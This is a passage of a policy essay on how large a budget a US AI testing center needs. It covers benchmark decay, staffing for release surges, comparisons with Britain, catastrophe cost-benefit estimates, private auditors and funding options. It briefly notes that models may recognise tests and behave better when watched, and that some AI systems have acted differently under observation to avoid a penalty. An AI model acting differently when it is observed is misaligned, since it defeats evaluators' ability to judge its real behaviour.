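Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this decline with a simple model. The usefulness of a question for telling leading models apart is:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and z, from 0 to 1, is how predictable the question has become to developers or models. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. As models improve, the easier questions stop being informative, and testers need harder ones, which fewer experts can write.

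Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost of replacing test questions rises faster and faster, but they assume this rather than measure it. AI tools for writing tests could slow the increase. Their case for public money is stronger. A company that makes a good test captures only part of the benefit, so private firms will probably spend too little on keeping tests up to date.

Tests of behaviour can also lose their value when models learn to recognise them, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, cites an early precedent in which AI systems behaved differently under observation to avoid a penalty. When models can recognise a test, testers have to make the setting more realistic, even if the task is still hard enough.

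Renewing tests is therefore a holding cost, like replacing expired vaccines. Suppose 60 of the center's 70 developers could build a complete set of tests in a year. If the tests lasted five years, 12 people could keep the set current for about $4 million a year, and the other 48 could move to other work. If the tests lasted 18 months, renewal would take 40 people and about $14 million a year, leaving only 20 free to move.

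Hiring 28 people to make up the difference would cost about $10 million, or $13 million with overhead, contracts and computing. If the original computing budget also doubled, an equipped center would need roughly $100 million a year rather than $84 million, or a little over $90 million if the 10% for overhead has been counted twice. A shelf life of 18 months is only a guess, but evidence from METR and newer benchmarks makes it more plausible than "many years".

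### Planning for busy weeks

A center that hires enough people for its average workload will often have too few. Suppose companies release 30 models a year, and testing each one takes six people three weeks. That is 540 weeks of work, which 12 people could do if each worked 45 weeks a year. But if four models arrive together, testing them at the same time takes 24 people. With 12, the center would finish two models after three weeks and the other two after six, when the public might already be using them.

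The table shows the estimated risk of a delay, meaning how often there would be more models to test than teams to test them. It assumes that releases come at random through the year and that every team is available all year.

| Teams of six | Staff | Share of the year with too few teams | Yearly cost at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 25% | $4.2 million |
| 3 | 18 | 10% | $6.3 million |
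| 4 | 24 | 3% | $8.4 million |
| 5 | 30 | 1% | $10.5 million |

The last team added, like the last units in a stockpile, gets the least use. The fourth team would test for about five weeks a year, so it is worth having if on-time results in those weeks are worth the $2.1 million it costs. Releases are probably more clustered than random ones would be, because companies respond to each other's launches, which strengthens the case for a fourth or fifth team.

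METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may not measure a model until some time after release and may skip some releases entirely.

Spare testers can write new tests. With four teams, an average of fewer than two would be testing a model at any time, which leaves more than half of the staff's time for this work. The center could therefore meet some of its need to renew its tests with the people it keeps for busy weeks, as long as they can put the new tests aside when a model arrives. The 39 people in the estimate for monitoring and running tests would be enough for four teams, with 15 left over.

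### Matching Britain's share

The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain does. This figure is hard to reproduce. British public spending is roughly £1.35 trillion a year, and AISI's £66 million for 2025–26 is about 0.005% of that. The same share of about $7 trillion in US federal spending would be around $340 million. Because the British total includes local government, a closer comparison would add American state and local spending, which would raise the figure to around $500 million.

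Any of these figures would show that Britain gives AI testing a higher priority, relative to its means. They can't show how much testing the United States needs, because a model is equally hard to test in either country. If testing budgets were set in proportion to public spending, a country with a tenth of Britain's spending would have less than £7 million to test the same models, enough for perhaps a couple of dozen people.

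A larger country has some reason to spend more, because the same reduction in risk protects more people. A test that isn't quite worth its cost to Britain might be worth it to the United States. But the two countries' testing bodies have agreed to share research and testing, according to Transformer, so neither needs to repeat everything the other does.

The think tank also points out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. This is a good reason to think the country can afford the center, but it isn't evidence that the center would achieve anything.

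### What the economics of catastrophe can say

The third method begins with the harm AI might do. Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from published estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the risk is constant over the century, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, based on these estimates.

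Shulman and Thornley then propose a set of precautions costing less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that these would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the precautions would save about 181,500 of 330 million American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US transport department's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, still more than the cost. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

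In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP, or about $4.6 trillion, every year for ten years to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. This baseline estimate assumes that the risk is 1% over the decade, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. It also values each life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

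Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the simulations, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

The baseline figures in the March 2025 version of Jones's paper are inconsistent. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American, at a GDP of $85,000 per person. Jones finds that this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model seems to count ten years of lost consumption as one year. If it counted the full cost, the baseline inputs would justify no spending.

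The simpler argument behind the paper still holds. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost $8,500 per person, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. This calculation does not show whether any programme could achieve that reduction.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid AI catastrophe, even under some of the lowest expert estimates of the risk. But they assume the spending would remove the danger completely, which no actual programme offers.

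None of these studies estimates how much risk a testing body would remove. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance out of about $320 billion in itemised costs, and about 94% of the total is for defence against pandemics and biological weapons. Their figure of a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is a judgement about all the measures together. Jones's assumption about effectiveness applies to spending comparable in size to the whole economy, so it is no guide to what the first $84 million would achieve.

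### The break-even point

The table shows how much risk the center would have to remove to justify $84 million a year, calculated by dividing that cost by the loss from each of three kinds of disaster. The first and last losses count only deaths, valued at $7 million each, and the second is an estimate, cited by Shulman and Thornley, of what COVID-19 cost the United States.

| Disaster | Loss to the United States | Reduction in yearly chance needed |
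|---|---|---|
| Attack that kills 10,000 Americans | $70 billion | 1 in 830 |
| Pandemic as costly as COVID-19 | $16 trillion | 1 in 190,000 |
| Catastrophe that kills five-ninths of Americans | $1,280 trillion | 1 in 15 million |

If the largest disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the center would have to reduce that chance by only one part in 15,000. If the yearly chance were 1 in a million, the center would have to reduce it by about a fifteenth.

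A risk reduction of 1 in 15 million seems easy to achieve, but nobody could measure it. It also doesn't determine how large the center should be, because a budget ten times larger would need a reduction of only 1 in 1.5 million, which seems almost as easy. The useful comparison is between the last $10 million of the budget and the extra risk it would remove.

Suppose the yearly chance of a model causing a disaster as costly as COVID-19 is 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the center has a 5% chance of finding the danger when the developer has missed it, officials have a 20% chance of acting on the finding, and their action has a 50% chance of working. The center then lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 200,000. That reduction is worth $80 million, almost exactly what the center costs.

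Suppose that doubling the budget would raise the chance of finding the danger from 5% to 6%. That would cost another $84 million and add $16 million in benefit. Raising the chance that officials act from 20% to 40% would add $80 million in benefit, and might require little more than a clear rule about who must respond to a bad result. All these inputs are invented, and a high enough chance of disaster would justify the larger budget. But the calculation shows why the center's lack of authority affects how large it should be.

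### Private auditors

Private auditors licensed by the center could do some of the testing, as the draft Great American AI Act proposes. Private firms can pay market salaries and hire more people as the number of models grows, and developers would pay for the audits. But auditors that want to be rehired have a reason to be lenient, unless the government assigns auditors to companies. Some tests also require secret information that few private firms would have access to.

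The center would still need testers to check the auditors' work. If it repeated one audit in five, it would test six models a year instead of 30. That would occupy about two and a half people on average, but testing even one model would take a full team of six. Licensing could therefore reduce the number of testers considerably, but not in proportion to the number of tests.

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each voluntarily agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they also promised to put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

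These promises could produce more regular testing than the center can afford, and they will take effect sooner than any bill. But the auditors have no deadline to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The arrangement also does not cover Chinese developers, whose models the center has tested.

### Borrowed staff and other money

The center could borrow specialists from universities and other agencies, or charge those agencies for tests. The Institute for Progress regards these as stopgaps that wouldn't be enough even for a limited center. Borrowed specialists could work better as surge capacity. Twelve permanent testers and twelve trained reservists could handle four models at once and would cost less than 24 permanent testers. But the reservists would need regular practice, and their own agencies might refuse to release them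 in a serious AI emergency.

NIST could also move money from its main research account, which has about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible. An $84 million center would take about 11% of the flexible part, leaving less for NIST's other laboratories. Another option is a bill to create a NIST foundation that could accept money from companies and charities. That money might suit training schemes, but donations from developers would be a poor way to pay for testing their models.

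A compulsory fee is safer, because a developer can't withdraw it after a bad result. Spread over 30 models a year, $84 million comes to $2.8 million each. A leading company could easily pay that, but the fee might stop a university or a small firm from releasing a model. A levy based on revenue or computing power would avoid this problem and, like the German oil levy, bring in money without a yearly vote. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips used for AI to fund safety research. Some developers might accept a modest charge, since OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money, according to ABC News.

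### Spending on resilience instead

Instead of testing models, a government could prepare for the harm that AI might cause. Storing a respirator costs $0.20 a year, so $84 million a year would keep 420 million in storage. They would be useful in any respiratory pandemic, whether or not AI had played a part in it, and nobody would first have to recognise a dangerous model or persuade officials to act against it. Such preparations also help when anyone can already download a dangerous model and testing can no longer keep it from the public.

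Most of the precautions that Shulman and Thornley recommend are of this kind. One is a network that would search waterways and sewage for new pathogens. It would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. They argue that the pandemic measures are worthwhile even if there were no risk of a global catastrophe. If another pandemic would cost $16 trillion, lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year.

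The running cost of that network alone is more than 120 times the budget of an equipped testing center, so cancelling the center would hardly help pay for it. Test results could make the larger spending more effective. For example, if testers found that models had become much better at helping with one kind of pathogen, officials would know which vaccines and detection methods to pay for first. But respirators and sewage monitoring would do little against an AI system its operators could no longer control.
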